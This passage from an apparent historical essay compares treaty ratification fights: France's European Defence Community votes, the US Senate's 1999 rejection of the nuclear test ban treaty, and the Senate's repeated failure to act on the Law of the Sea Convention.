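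By the end of 1953, journalists were openly saying that the treaty lacked the votes to pass. The Spectator's *A Crisis in the Alliance* observed during the November debate that the Assembly had shown no majority for joining a military community with Germany, and that even a government victory would show support only for setting conditions. Time described deputies who had spent months deliberately avoiding a decision. Édouard Daladier, another former prime minister and an opponent of the treaty, demanded in the November debate that supporters and opponents "must be counted" (as quoted in Papers Past's *France's Role in Europe*).

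Committee votes in June 1954 were stronger evidence of opposition to the treaty. The first committee to vote belonged to the French Union Assembly, a consultative body on overseas affairs. The Press' *Consultative Body Rejects Plan* (1954) reports that the committee rejected the treaty after two Socialists defied their party. The Socialist split that did so much damage to the treaty in August was already visible in this vote. Almost all the National Assembly committees that examined the treaty then reported against it.

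The votes that governments won in these years were the most misleading evidence, because a foreign diplomat who counted only results could have concluded that the project had a dependable majority. The Assembly endorsed it in some form in October 1950, February 1952 and November 1953, but none of these votes was on whether to ratify the treaty France signed. The first endorsed a plan that left France its own army, and in the other two a deputy who voted no risked bringing down the government.

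## The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in the US Senate

President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. French governments had held back the defence treaty for two years because they feared losing the vote, but American supporters of the test ban demanded a vote without knowing that opponents already had enough votes to defeat it. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the test ban treaty and 51 against, leaving it 19 votes short of the required two thirds. The Senate had not defeated a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

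The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size and has no end date. It provides for 321 monitoring stations to detect violations and for on-site inspections of suspected ones. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and was maintaining its weapons through "stockpile stewardship", a programme of computer simulation, laboratory experiments and warhead inspections that cost $4.5 billion a year. Clinton had also made American membership conditional on six promises, called safeguards. Under the last, Safeguard F, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer vouch for a weapon type they considered critical.

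Terry Deibel reconstructed the Senate fight in *The Death of a Treaty* (Foreign Affairs, 2002), quoting aides from both parties and the White House. The official record supports most of his account but corrects it on a few points.

### Two years in committee

Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to Clinton in January 1998 that the test ban would have to wait until the administration submitted two unrelated agreements, on missile defence and climate change. The administration submitted neither, and the treaty stayed in committee. Helms later listed 14 hearings at which witnesses had discussed it, but the list in the Congressional Record's *Remarks by Senators on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) includes sessions on the foreign affairs budget, China and Iraq. Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that none of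 the 14 had been about the treaty itself.

The White House did little to break the deadlock. Daryl Kimball, who ran a coalition of groups campaigning for the treaty, complained in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that the administration never appointed anyone to coordinate support. Clinton's impeachment and the war over Kosovo then took up the first half of 1999. Senate Democrats thought the president was not trying, but a White House aide told Deibel that a loud presidential campaign would have turned the treaty into a way to attack Republicans, whose votes it needed to pass.

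Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, worked hard to defeat the treaty. The contents list of *Senate Hearing 105-267* shows that two laboratory chiefs had answered his written questions about it by the end of September 1997, within days of its arrival in the Senate. In the spring of 1999, Kyl and a few colleagues began asking like-minded Republicans how they would vote, avoiding anyone who might reveal the effort. They prepared briefing books for waverers and arranged meetings and calls with former defense secretaries and weapons scientists. A treaty fails if 34 of 100 senators oppose it. Kimball reports that Kyl had 34 opponents by 14 September, and Deibel puts the number at 42 by the end of the month.

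Supporters did not know how many Republicans had pledged to vote against the treaty. In September they believed that 20 to 25 senators were undecided and that they needed about 15 of them, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. If Deibel's figure for the pledges is right, the treaty would have won only 58 votes even if every Democrat and every unpledged Republican had supported it.

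Meanwhile the Democrats campaigned in public. In July all 45 signed a letter asking Helms for hearings and a vote, but he refused. On 8 September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to obstruct the Senate's other business until the treaty reached the floor. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, warned two days later that if the Senate took up the treaty without proper consideration, "it could be defeated". On 22 September, according to Kimball, Democratic leaders and White House officials discussed the danger of a snap vote but thought it unlikely.

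### Twelve days

On 30 September, Lott offered them a vote within a week, after ten hours of debate. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, bargained for more time, and on 1 October the two sides agreed that the vote could take place as early as 12 October. They made the deal by unanimous consent, the Senate's usual way of arranging its business, which lets a single senator block an agreement or any later change to it. No senator objected to the deal.

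The agreement allowed each party's leadership one amendment. (Deibel mentions only the Democrats' amendment.) The limit mattered because the Senate often wins over doubters by attaching conditions to its consent, as it had with the Chemical Weapons Convention two years before. The Democrats used their amendment for Clinton's six safeguards, which offered hesitant Republicans nothing new because the White House had announced them in 1995.

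Some Democrats suspected a trap, since Lott had little reason to release the treaty unless he could defeat it. The party accepted his terms anyway because it had demanded a vote for months and would have looked foolish refusing one. Democrats also thought that continued neglect would be as damaging as defeat, that some Republicans would be reluctant to cast the deciding vote against a popular treaty, and that a defeat might at least help Democrats in the 2000 election. Deibel reports that White House staff told Daschle and Biden to turn the offer down. The Arms Control Association says only that the Democrats accepted "in consultation with the White House", which leaves open that they ignored this advice.

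Both parties later cited statistics about the time allowed. The figures that Daschle, Helms and Lott gave on the day of the vote show how each side could claim to be right (Congressional Record, 1999).

| Treaty | Foreign Relations Committee hearings | Debate in the full Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles (INF), 1988 | 23 days | 9 days |
| Strategic arms (START I), 1992 | 19 days | 5 days, 9½ hours in all |
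| Strategic arms (START II), 1996 | 8 days | 3 days, 6 hours in all |
| Test ban, 1999 | 1 day | 15 or 16 hours |

The test ban got more hours of debate than either START treaty but far less committee work. *Why the Senate Rejected the CTBT and the Implications of Its Demise* (Kyl, 2000) claims that senators debated it for longer than START I, START II and a treaty on conventional forces combined. By Helms's figures, those three took 21½ hours in total, so the claim is true of the 22 hours he said the Senate had scheduled for the test ban, but not of the actual debate. The lack of committee work probably mattered more than the lost debate time. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican who knew the subject well and voted no, admitted that many senators knew little about the treaty.

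### Why the Senate did not postpone the vote

On 5 October, senators of both parties told Clinton over dinner that the treaty would lose. The administration kept promoting it in public but began looking for a way to postpone the vote.

Most senators wanted to postpone the decision. John Warner, a Republican opponent of the treaty, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic supporter, circulated a letter asking to leave it to the next Congress, which would meet in 2001. The Congressional Record's *Letter signed by 62 Senators requesting a delay on consideration* (1999) lists 24 Republicans and 38 Democrats. Dorgan, who had done much to force the vote, is not listed.

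In return for a delay, Lott asked Clinton for a written request and a promise not to bring the treaty back while in office. Clinton sent the request on 11 October but would not make the promise, because other governments would have taken it to mean that the United States had given up on the subject for over a year. Daschle then offered his own pledge not to bring up the treaty until 2001, barring "extraordinary circumstances". Lott seemed ready to accept, but changing the agreement required unanimous consent, and Helms, Kyl and a few others told him they would refuse it.

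The Senate could have avoided a final vote on the treaty through a motion decided by simple majority. It had set the treaty aside to deal with a farm spending bill, and Lott had to win a vote to return to it. If five of the 24 Republicans who had signed the letter had joined the 45 Democrats, the motion would have failed and the treaty would have stayed on the calendar. None did, and the motion passed by 55 to 45. Even the four Republicans who later voted for the treaty supported the motion. Lott had made it a test of the party's control of the Senate's schedule, and Warner explained afterwards that Republicans should never have to challenge their own leader in this way.

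Helms also argued that international law would bind the United States to the treaty's terms unless the Senate explicitly rejected it. This overstated Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which only requires a signatory not to defeat a treaty's purpose, although a test explosion would obviously do that. Daschle replied that the president alone could end a signatory's duty, by announcing that the country would not join. Events supported Daschle. Five days after the vote, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to foreign governments that the United States would continue to act as a signatory.

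Forty-four Democrats and four Republicans voted for the treaty. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a Democrat who was angry about the procedure, answered "present".

### The reliability of untested weapons

The most influential objection in the debate concerned the reliability of America's own arsenal. Six former secretaries of defense who had served Republican presidents wrote that without testing, confidence in the weapons "would inevitably decline". Kyl pointed out that about a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that in three quarters of those cases only testing had revealed the problem.

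Kimball countered with a 1996 study by the three weapons laboratories. It covered some 830 defects found in stockpiled weapons between 1958 and 1993, and tests had discovered fewer than 1 percent of them. Kyl's figures counted designs with at least one serious flaw, while Kimball's counted individual defects, most of which inspectors found by taking warheads apart. A senator could reasonably conclude from both that testing had seldom been needed but had occasionally been very important.

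The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories were the obvious people to judge whether the United States could maintain its deterrent without testing. When Clinton visited Los Alamos in February 1998, they said that stockpile stewardship would make this possible. They sounded much less sure when they testified to the Armed Services Committee on 7 October 1999, and opponents of the treaty quoted their testimony on the Senate floor the next day.

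The written statements show a smaller change than the debate suggested. Tarter (1999), in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*, told the committee on behalf of the Livermore laboratory that the "bottom line remains the same": the programme had an excellent chance of success but was "not a sure thing". Browne (1999), in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship*, was also confident on behalf of Los Alamos, provided that the programme had full support. But Browne added that several trends were lowering this confidence each year. Budgets had fallen short, the workload had grown, Congress and the administration had imposed unfunded tasks, and inspectors were finding more problems in the weapons. Nobody yet knew whether the plutonium cores of warheads would deteriorate gradually or fail suddenly.

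Paul Robinson of the Sandia laboratory was the most critical. In testimony quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, he warned that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero yield while other countries tested up to the limit of what could be detected. Stockpile stewardship could not resolve this objection because it concerned the terms of the treaty.

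To explain the change in tone, Deibel suggests that the directors may have learned something new, spoken as scientists who never promise certainty, or seen that the treaty would be defeated and wanted to be on the winning side. Kimball suspects that they stressed the difficulties to protect their budgets. Browne's list gives this some support, since most of it is about money and workload. But the rise in defects was a technical matter, and at least its scale was new since 1998. When a Democratic senator pressed them, all three directors said they could support the treaty with full funding and the six safeguards. They repeated their confidence in a joint letter the next day, by which time the floor debate had begun.

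Supporters also replied that technicians could remake ageing parts to their original specifications any number of times, as the physicist Richard Garwin told the Foreign Relations Committee. Kyl answered that the plutonium Los Alamos now made was purer than the old material, and nobody knew whether the impurities mattered. Supporters also pointed to the option of withdrawing under Safeguard F. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, dismissed this in a letter to Helms as more theoretical than practical, because a country would be very reluctant to leave a treaty with so many members.

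Later evidence has mostly favoured the treaty's supporters. In 2002 a National Academies committee that included a former director of Sandia and a former Livermore weapons designer studied the technical concerns that senators had raised. It judged that the United States could keep confidence in its existing weapons under the treaty if it spent enough, and a second Academies committee reached the same conclusion in 2012. JASON, an independent advisory group that reviewed the laboratories' research, reported in 2006 that most plutonium cores should last at least a century. This eased Browne's worst fear, although in 2019 JASON called for more research on ageing and a quick return to manufacturing cores. Kyl had also said that stewardship could not succeed without the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that was then late and over budget. It opened in 2009, and the laboratories had certified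 the weapons every year in the meantime.

None of this gives the treaty's opponents the guarantee they wanted. A decade after the vote, a congressional commission on nuclear strategy split over the test ban. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* quotes the members who opposed it, who still saw "real technical risks" that no scientific programme could remove. Kyl was still calling for tests in 2009. Kimball replied in *Why We Don't Need to Resume Nuclear Testing* (2009) that there was no technical or military reason to hold any.

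### The effect on other countries

Opponents also doubted that the ban would stop anyone from acquiring nuclear weapons. A country does not need to test a simple weapon. The United States, for example, never tested the type it dropped on Hiroshima. Kyl noted that China, France, India and Pakistan had all tested since the United States stopped in 1992. Kissinger argued that local rivalries drive such decisions.

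Supporters mostly conceded the point about simple bombs. But they argued that a ban would make it harder to move from these to thermonuclear warheads compact enough for missiles. In such warheads, a small fission explosion sets off a much larger one, and designers can hardly trust the device without testing it. Supporters concluded that a ban would preserve the American lead. The 2012 Academies committee broadly agreed. It found that a country new to thermonuclear weapons would need tests of several kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) to have confidence in them, and that monitors would probably detect tests of that size.

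Helms predicted that North Korea would refuse to sign the treaty, and it did refuse, testing six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017. He also expected India and Pakistan to test again whatever the Senate did. Neither has done so, although neither has signed. These cases show that a determined government can ignore the ban and that others may refrain from testing without joining it. They provide little evidence of what the treaty would have achieved in force, because it has never taken effect.

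### Detecting small tests

The treaty banned all nuclear explosions, which raised the question of whether very small ones could be detected. An opponent told the Senate that a country could make an explosion look up to 70 times smaller by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. A 5-kiloton test would then resemble one of about 70 tons. Intelligence agencies could not say what the Russians had been doing at their Arctic test site that autumn. An inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council, and the inspected state could bar inspectors from up to 50 square kilometres.

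The CTBT bans nuclear explosions, but there was no agreed definition of one. Dorsey (2010), in *The CTBT and Zero Yield*, notes that the words "zero", "yield" and "threshold" do not appear in the treaty. The Clinton administration had decided not to seek a technical definition because it expected that negotiating one would be extremely difficult.

Supporters answered that any test small enough to hide would be too small to matter. According to Kimball, an explosion below a few hundred tons cannot show whether a thermonuclear weapon works. On this view, a country that cheated would run a real risk of exposure for a small gain. Robinson disputed that the gain would be small, telling senators that tests below a kiloton could be useful for certain designs.

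The Academies studies were closer to the supporters' position. The 2002 committee found that the network could reliably detect explosions of about 100 tons in hard rock across most of the northern hemisphere's land, and that even a country testing in a cavity could not be confident of hiding an explosion larger than one or two kilotons. In 2006 the network, still unfinished, detected North Korea's first test, which was below a kiloton. In 2012 the second committee judged that monitoring was better than experts had predicted in 1999.

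The opponents were right that nobody can verify a limit of exactly zero yield, and this is still true. Suspicions of very small tests are therefore hard to prove or dispel. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to a zero-yield standard. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of conducting a small, muffled test in June 2020, but the organisation that runs the monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test.

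### Why the endorsements did not help

Thirty-two Nobel laureates in physics endorsed the treaty, as did the serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and four former chairmen. The leaders of France, Britain and Germany jointly appealed to the Senate in The New York Times. Polls put public support at 70 to 80 percent.

Much of this came too late. Clinton gathered the laureates and generals at the White House on 6 October (Clinton 1999, *Remarks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*), and the three European leaders published their article on 8 October. Kyl's senators had already committed themselves in September. By the end of 8 October, Warner, Lugar and other Republicans whom supporters had hoped to win over had announced their opposition to the treaty.

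Republican senators also had experts of their own. James Schlesinger, who had run both the Defense and Energy departments, briefed them in person, and Deibel's sources thought that this changed several minds. A senator could oppose the treaty without deciding which experts were right, because disagreement among respected people about something so dangerous was reason enough. Even the treaty's supporters could raise doubts. In a *Senate Floor Speech*, Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas recalled telling General John Shalikashvili, who supported the treaty and was then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that she was sceptical about stewardship. She said he replied that he was too, because "I just don't know".

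Public support for the treaty was broad but shallow. An opponent of the treaty cited a 1998 University of New Mexico poll in which 54 percent thought it important that the United States be able to test if a problem developed in its weapons, and only 15.5 percent disagreed. Many of the same people presumably told other pollsters that they favoured a ban. Few voters were likely to choose a senator on this question, but conservative activists cared a good deal about it and had influence in Republican primaries and fundraising. The Republicans gambled that the public would soon forget the vote. Al Gore devoted his first campaign advertisement to it, but other issues decided the 2000 election.

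### A total and permanent ban

Deibel's main conclusion is that, with a treaty banning all nuclear tests forever, Clinton asked senators to be nearly certain about matters nobody could be certain of, including how weapons would age, how well monitoring would work and what wars the country might face. A narrower or shorter ban would have required less certainty.

The opponents' own words support this. Kissinger ended by declining to recommend a ban "of unlimited duration". Schlesinger's testimony attacked the treaty's permanence, and Hutchison said that for a permanent treaty "close is not good enough". The most revealing evidence came after the vote, when many Republicans still wanted the United States to refrain from testing even though they had rejected a permanent ban, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), a US government news service.

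Earlier presidents had sought weaker limits on testing. The 1963 treaty banned tests above ground, and the 1974 treaty limited the size of underground tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Schlesinger recalled that Jimmy Carter sought a ten-year ban that would have allowed explosions of up to two kilotons. Clinton's own negotiators at first wanted to permit very small tests and to include an option to withdraw after ten years, but they dropped both because other governments objected. As with the European army, the changes that made the treaty acceptable abroad reduced its support at home.

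Deibel admits that a partial ban would have been harder to negotiate and less effective against proliferation. Safeguard F was also meant to make a permanent promise less frightening, but it persuaded very few Republicans. Helms, who called the treaty a "worthless piece of paper", would surely have opposed a ten-year version too. The conclusion applies to the Republicans in the middle, and nobody offered them a weaker treaty.

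Republican leaders maintained that the treaty had failed on its merits. Kyl (1999), in *The Real Story*, mocked the search for hidden motives. The best evidence for this view is that several moderates voted no. The Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* names Lugar, who had consistently supported earlier arms control agreements, and Olympia Snowe of Maine, neither of them an isolationist. Kimball objects that 34 senators had committed themselves before the October hearings, but most Democrats had also made up their minds by then, as Kyl often pointed out.

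Party loyalty and the rule of unanimous consent led the Senate to vote on the treaty that week, even though 62 members had asked it not to. The treaty's merits can explain why it lacked the 67 votes it needed, but not why the Senate formally rejected it then instead of postponing the vote.

A delay might not have saved the treaty. Of the 62 senators who signed the letter asking for more time, 41 voted for the treaty, and the other 21 were Byrd and 20 Republicans. Supporters had 48 votes and needed 19 more. If they had kept all 48 and looked for the rest among the letter's signers, they would have had to win over 19 of those 21. More hearings might have persuaded some of them, and a ban with a time limit might have persuaded more, but getting 19 would have been difficult.

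## The Law of the Sea Convention in the US Senate

Negotiators rewrote the part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that the United States had rejected, so the convention is a better test of whether rewriting a treaty wins over its critics. The test ban vote cannot show this, because nobody offered the Senate a weaker ban. Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all supported the revised convention, as did the Navy, the oil industry and the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it twice, but in more than thirty years the full Senate has never voted on it.

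### The seabed rules of 1982

Most of the convention concerns older uses of the sea. It lets a coastal state control the fish, oil and minerals within 200 nautical miles of its shore, and the seabed beyond that where its continental shelf extends further. It also protects the passage of ships, submarines and aircraft through international straits. These rules suited the United States, whose navy operates worldwide and whose 200-mile zone under the convention is the largest of any country.

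The trouble was Part XI, which covers the seabed beyond every country's jurisdiction. Lumps of rock there, called nodules, contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Part XI treats these minerals as the common heritage of mankind and puts all mining of them under an International Seabed Authority in Jamaica. The Authority would license companies, inspect their installations and share out revenue among states. It would also do its own mining through a branch called the Enterprise, whose first mine member states had to help pay for.

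To protect countries that mined nickel on land, Part XI capped seabed production for up to 25 years. The cap equalled the growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before seabed mining began, plus 60 percent of the growth after that. If consumption rose from 600,000 to 720,000 tonnes in those five years and later reached 920,000, all seabed mines together could produce 120,000 tonnes plus 60 percent of 200,000, or 240,000 tonnes a year. The Enterprise had first claim on 38,000 tonnes of this total.

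The Authority's "supreme organ" was an Assembly in which each member had one vote. A Council of 36 members held the executive power. Half its seats went to regions, and the rest to groups such as the main importers of the minerals and the main investors in seabed mining. Many of the Council's important decisions needed a three-quarters majority, so if every member voted, it took ten votes against a decision to block it.

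Part XI could also bind a country to amendments that its own legislature had rejected. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, the parties would hold a conference to review the system. If they had not reached agreement after five years, three quarters of them could adopt amendments, which would bind every party once three quarters had ratified them.

### Reagan's refusal

The negotiations had begun in 1973, and the text was nearly complete when Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 and ordered a review. On 29 January 1982, Reagan (1982) announced that most of the draft was acceptable and listed six objectives for changing the seabed rules. One was that the treaty should be likely to win the Senate's consent, which Reagan said meant that it should not force companies to transfer their technology or let national liberation movements receive money under it. Reagan said that if the negotiators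 met the objectives, "my administration will support ratification".

The conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982 without meeting the American demands. The vote was 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions, but the 21 countries that did not vote in favour produced more than 60 percent of the world's output. On 9 July Reagan (1982) refused to sign. He praised the rules on navigation and most other provisions, and objected only to those on seabed mining. He also conceded that there was not yet a market that would justify mining the deep seabed. The following year he announced that the United States would follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea without joining it.

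### The 1994 Agreement

By 1990 commercial mining was no longer expected before the next century, and many governments had more faith in markets. The UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, opened informal talks on fixing Part XI. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, the delegates met 15 times in four years and had the most difficulty with voting in the Council and with the Enterprise.

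A deadline helped the effort to fix the convention. It received its sixtieth ratification in November 1993, so it would take effect a year later, fixed or not. Almost all the states that had ratified by mid-1994 were developing countries (European Commission, *Communication from the Commission to the Council*, 1994). If the convention had not been fixed, the Authority would have started work without most of the countries able to finance it or mine the seabed.

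To fix Part XI, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The agreement overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. Any state that has joined the convention since then has accepted both.

| Reagan's objection in July 1982 | What the 1994 Agreement did |
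|---|---|
| The rules would deter mining | Abolished the production cap |
| The United States had too little say | Guaranteed it a Council seat and let small groups of members block decisions |
| Amendments could bind it without its approval | Abolished the review conference's power to impose them |
| Companies had to transfer technology | Made the Enterprise and developing countries seek it on commercial terms |
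| Qualified miners had no assured access | Made it hard for the Council to refuse an application |
| National liberation movements might share the money | Left the wording, but gave the United States a seat from which to block the rules for sharing |

The Agreement reserves a Council seat for the country that had the largest economy on 16 November 1994, the day the convention took effect. That country is the United States, which would keep the right to the seat even if another economy overtook it. The Agreement also divides the Council into voting groups called chambers. A decision that needs a two-thirds vote now fails if a majority of any one chamber opposes it. The importers and the investors have four seats each, so three votes in either group can block such a decision, whereas blocking one previously took at least ten votes.

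The Agreement shifts the burden to opponents of a mining application. Once the Authority's technical commission recommends an application, it is approved unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, vote against it. Two supporters in a chamber of four can therefore prevent its rejection. The Agreement also ended the duty to pay for the Enterprise's first mine and required the Enterprise to begin mining through joint ventures.

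The United States would have the veto that supporters often cited, but only over some decisions. The Council must agree by consensus on mining regulations, rules for sharing revenue and amendments to Part XI, so any single member can block them. The Finance Committee also works by consensus, and the Agreement guarantees seats on it to the five largest contributors, but only until the Authority can cover its own expenses. On most other matters, the United States would need two allies in its chamber to block a decision.

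The Agreement did not fully meet Reagan's demand that no amendment take effect without the Senate's approval. An American delegate in the Council could block an amendment to the mining rules. But if the delegate let it pass and three quarters of the parties ratified it, the amendment would bind the United States without a Senate vote. The Foreign Relations Committee later proposed a condition requiring the president to respect the Senate's constitutional role in such cases.

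### The committee votes of 2004 and 2007

Some senators opposed the repaired treaty before the United States had signed the Agreement, and a Senate resolution introduced in 1994 urged Clinton not to sign it. Clinton signed on 29 July and sent the Convention and the Agreement to the Senate in October, a month before elections gave the Republicans control. Jesse Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and the treaty made no progress while he held the post.

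The next push came from George W. Bush's Republican administration, which had little enthusiasm for the United Nations. John Bellinger, a former senior lawyer in Bush's White House and State Department, explained its reasoning to the committee in *Testimony of John B. Bellinger III* (2012). The administration reviewed the treaties it had inherited and declined to support the test ban. After studying the Law of the Sea Convention for a year, it told the Senate in February 2002 that approval was urgent. It wanted firm legal rights of passage for military operations after the attacks of September 2001, and it judged that the 1994 Agreement had dealt with all of Reagan's concerns.

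The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings in October 2003 and approved the convention in February 2004 by 19 votes to 0. The full Senate took no action, and the treaty returned to the committee when that Congress ended. Bush asked again in 2007, and on 31 October the committee approved it by 17 to 4. The committee's *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2007) names the four opponents, all Republicans: Norm Coleman, Jim DeMint, Johnny Isakson and David Vitter. Six other Republicans voted in favour. The Senate again did not take it up.

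The treaty had not changed between the two votes, but opposition to it had grown. Party control of the Senate does not explain the inaction, because Republicans had the majority in 2004 and Democrats had it in 2007. Sarah Palin, then governor of Alaska and a supporter of the treaty, wrote to the committee in 2007 that "a small group of senators" worried about sovereignty had thwarted it. Even without the votes to defeat a treaty, a small group can block it by withholding unanimous consent, so that debate would take days that the Senate's leaders would rather spend on something else.

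### Thirty-four opponents in 2012

John Kerry, the Democratic chairman of the committee in 2012, tried to avoid the haste that had hurt the test ban. He planned thorough hearings for the many senators who were new since 2007, and said at the first one that he did not intend to hold a vote before the November election. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Law of the Sea Convention (Treaty Doc. 103-39)* (2013) lists 17 witnesses, including the secretaries of state and defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, six other senior military officers and the heads of four business organisations. Only two witnesses spoke against joining, the former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Steven Groves of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

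DeMint had meanwhile been collecting signatures on a letter promising to vote no. On 16 July he announced that 34 senators opposed the treaty, enough to block it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is All Hope LOST for the Law of the Sea Treaty?*, 31 senators had signed the letter, which was addressed to Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader. Isakson had written separately to Kerry, and Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte had sent Reid a letter of their own. Some news reports instead described a single letter with 34 signatures.

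All 34 declared opponents were Republicans, now including Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader. The Democrats and their allies had 53 seats, so they needed 14 of the 47 Republicans to reach 67 votes, but only 13 had not declared against the treaty. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, a Republican who supported the treaty, said in Alaska Public Media's *Law of the Sea Opponents May Have Enough Votes to Block Ratification* (2012) that "when you're looking for 67", you count everyone very carefully.

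Kerry's delay had not kept the treaty out of the campaign. The Associated Press' *Sea Treaty all but dead, 34 GOP senators oppose* noted that Portman and Ayotte were both possible running mates for Mitt Romney, the likely Republican presidential candidate. Portman had been Bush's trade representative in 2005 and 2006, when the administration officially supported the convention.

DeMint published his count of the Law of the Sea Convention's opponents, which made a vote pointless, whereas Jon Kyl had kept his count of the test ban's opponents quiet. The Washington Times (2012) quoted DeMint's statement that the Senate would not ratify the convention that year.

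### The case against joining

The opponents' best argument was that the United States already had most of what the treaty offered. It had followed the navigation rules since 1983, and most countries accepted them as customary law, which also binds non-members. If the Navy could already sail where it wanted, joining would add obligations but few benefits.

Bellinger replied that customary law is uncertain and can change with states' behaviour. It also gives a country no seat on the Authority's Council and no say in the commission that reviews claims to the outer continental shelf, which was then considering Russia's Arctic claims. No company would invest billions in a mine or an oil field whose legal title other countries disputed.

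On navigation, the opponents had the stronger argument. Kerry himself told the committee that the United States had "effectively lived by the terms of the treaty for 30 years", and he could point to no passage the Navy had lost. Bellinger's reply is stronger on the seabed, because it is much harder to show that other states accept a right to mine outside the convention. Since 2025, however, Washington has moved to license such mining under its own law.

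Opponents also objected to the royalties that Article 82 of the convention requires states to pay on oil, gas and minerals from the continental shelf beyond 200 miles. A state pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site, then 1 percent of the value of that year's production in the sixth year. The rate rises by one percentage point a year to 7 percent in the twelfth. The Authority distributes the money among the parties. In the committee's 2007 report, DeMint and Vitter argued that it was unwise to create an international body with the power to tax.

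If a field produced $1 billion worth of oil a year for 20 years, the payments would come to $280 million over the sixth to twelfth years and $560 million over the last eight. The total of $840 million would be 4.2 percent of the field's output. Bellinger assumed that the US government would charge the oil company about 18 percent, which would bring in $3.6 billion. Even in the years with the highest payments, the Treasury would keep 11 of its 18 percentage points.

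The comparison depends on whether companies would drill there without the convention's protection. Bellinger assumed they would not, so the Treasury would get nothing if the United States stayed out. If they would drill anyway, joining would cost the United States $840 million on this field. American oil companies supported joining, which suggests that they valued the legal certainty. But an opponent could accept these figures and still refuse to let an international body distribute money from American oil.

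The opponents also found a real weakness in the convention's provisions for binding settlement of disputes. Members may exclude disputes over military activities, and the committee's draft resolution declared that each country alone decides which of its activities are military. DeMint and Vitter replied that the treaty contained no such rule, so a tribunal would probably decide for itself. The Senate could only state how it understood the text, because the convention forbids reservations, which let a country opt out of a provision. The South China Morning Post's *Why won't the US, wary of China's ambitions* reports that the convention's tribunal can determine whether a dispute is military.

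Their argument was weaker when they claimed that foreign governments could use the pollution clauses to impose the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty the United States had not joined. They cited Ireland's case against Britain over a nuclear plant on land. But the convention requires members only to take international standards on land-based pollution "into account" when they write their own laws. Bellinger thought the risk of environmental lawsuits was low, and that the United States would face a higher risk of litigation if it claimed seabed resources without joining.

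DeMint and Vitter's last main objection was that the United States would pay 22 percent of the Authority's costs but have only one vote in the Assembly and no veto. They were right about the Assembly, but it must either base its financial decisions on the Council's recommendations or return those recommendations to the Council. Bellinger added that the Authority had fewer than 50 employees, had no power over the oceans beyond deep-seabed mining, and had been operating for 18 years regardless of American objections. Its critics should therefore want the United States on the Council, where it could restrain the Authority.

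### What the repair achieved

Outside the United States, the 1994 Agreement achieved what its negotiators had hoped. Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan, which had stayed out over Part XI, all joined. By October 2007 the convention had 155 parties, including every NATO member except Turkey and the United States. The Agreement also satisfied the Bush administration and, in 2004, every member of the Senate committee who voted. The treaty might have passed that year if the full Senate had voted promptly, though the committee's unanimous vote is weak evidence about the 81 senators who took no part in it.

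The 1994 changes to Part XI did not satisfy the convention's opponents in 2007 and 2012, partly because they were no longer making Reagan's objections. They objected to the royalties on the continental shelf and the general system for settling disputes, neither of which was in Part XI or on Reagan's list in July 1982. The 1994 negotiators had therefore left both unchanged. They could in principle have rewritten them, but each further change would have reopened bargains with countries that had already ratified the convention.

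Other objections would have remained however the treaty was rewritten. James Malone, Reagan's chief negotiator on the treaty, wrote in 1984 that the seabed rules promoted "a form of global collectivism". In 1995, after the rules had been revised, Malone insisted that all the provisions behind this criticism remained. In their letter, quoted by the fishing-industry news site Saving Seafood (2012), Portman and Ayotte wrote, "No international organization owns the seas." A permanent seat, a veto or a lower royalty would not satisfy someone who thinks that no international body should control these resources.

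Reagan may have been such an opponent. DeMint and Vitter quoted his diary for 29 June 1982, which records a decision not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". If so, Reagan had abandoned his January promise to support a corrected treaty before he publicly refused to sign in July, and negotiators later spent four years meeting his conditions when doing so would not have won his support. But the evidence is a single diary line, and ten days later Reagan publicly objected only to the mining rules. Two of his secretaries of state, Alexander Haig and George Shultz, later supported the repaired treaty.

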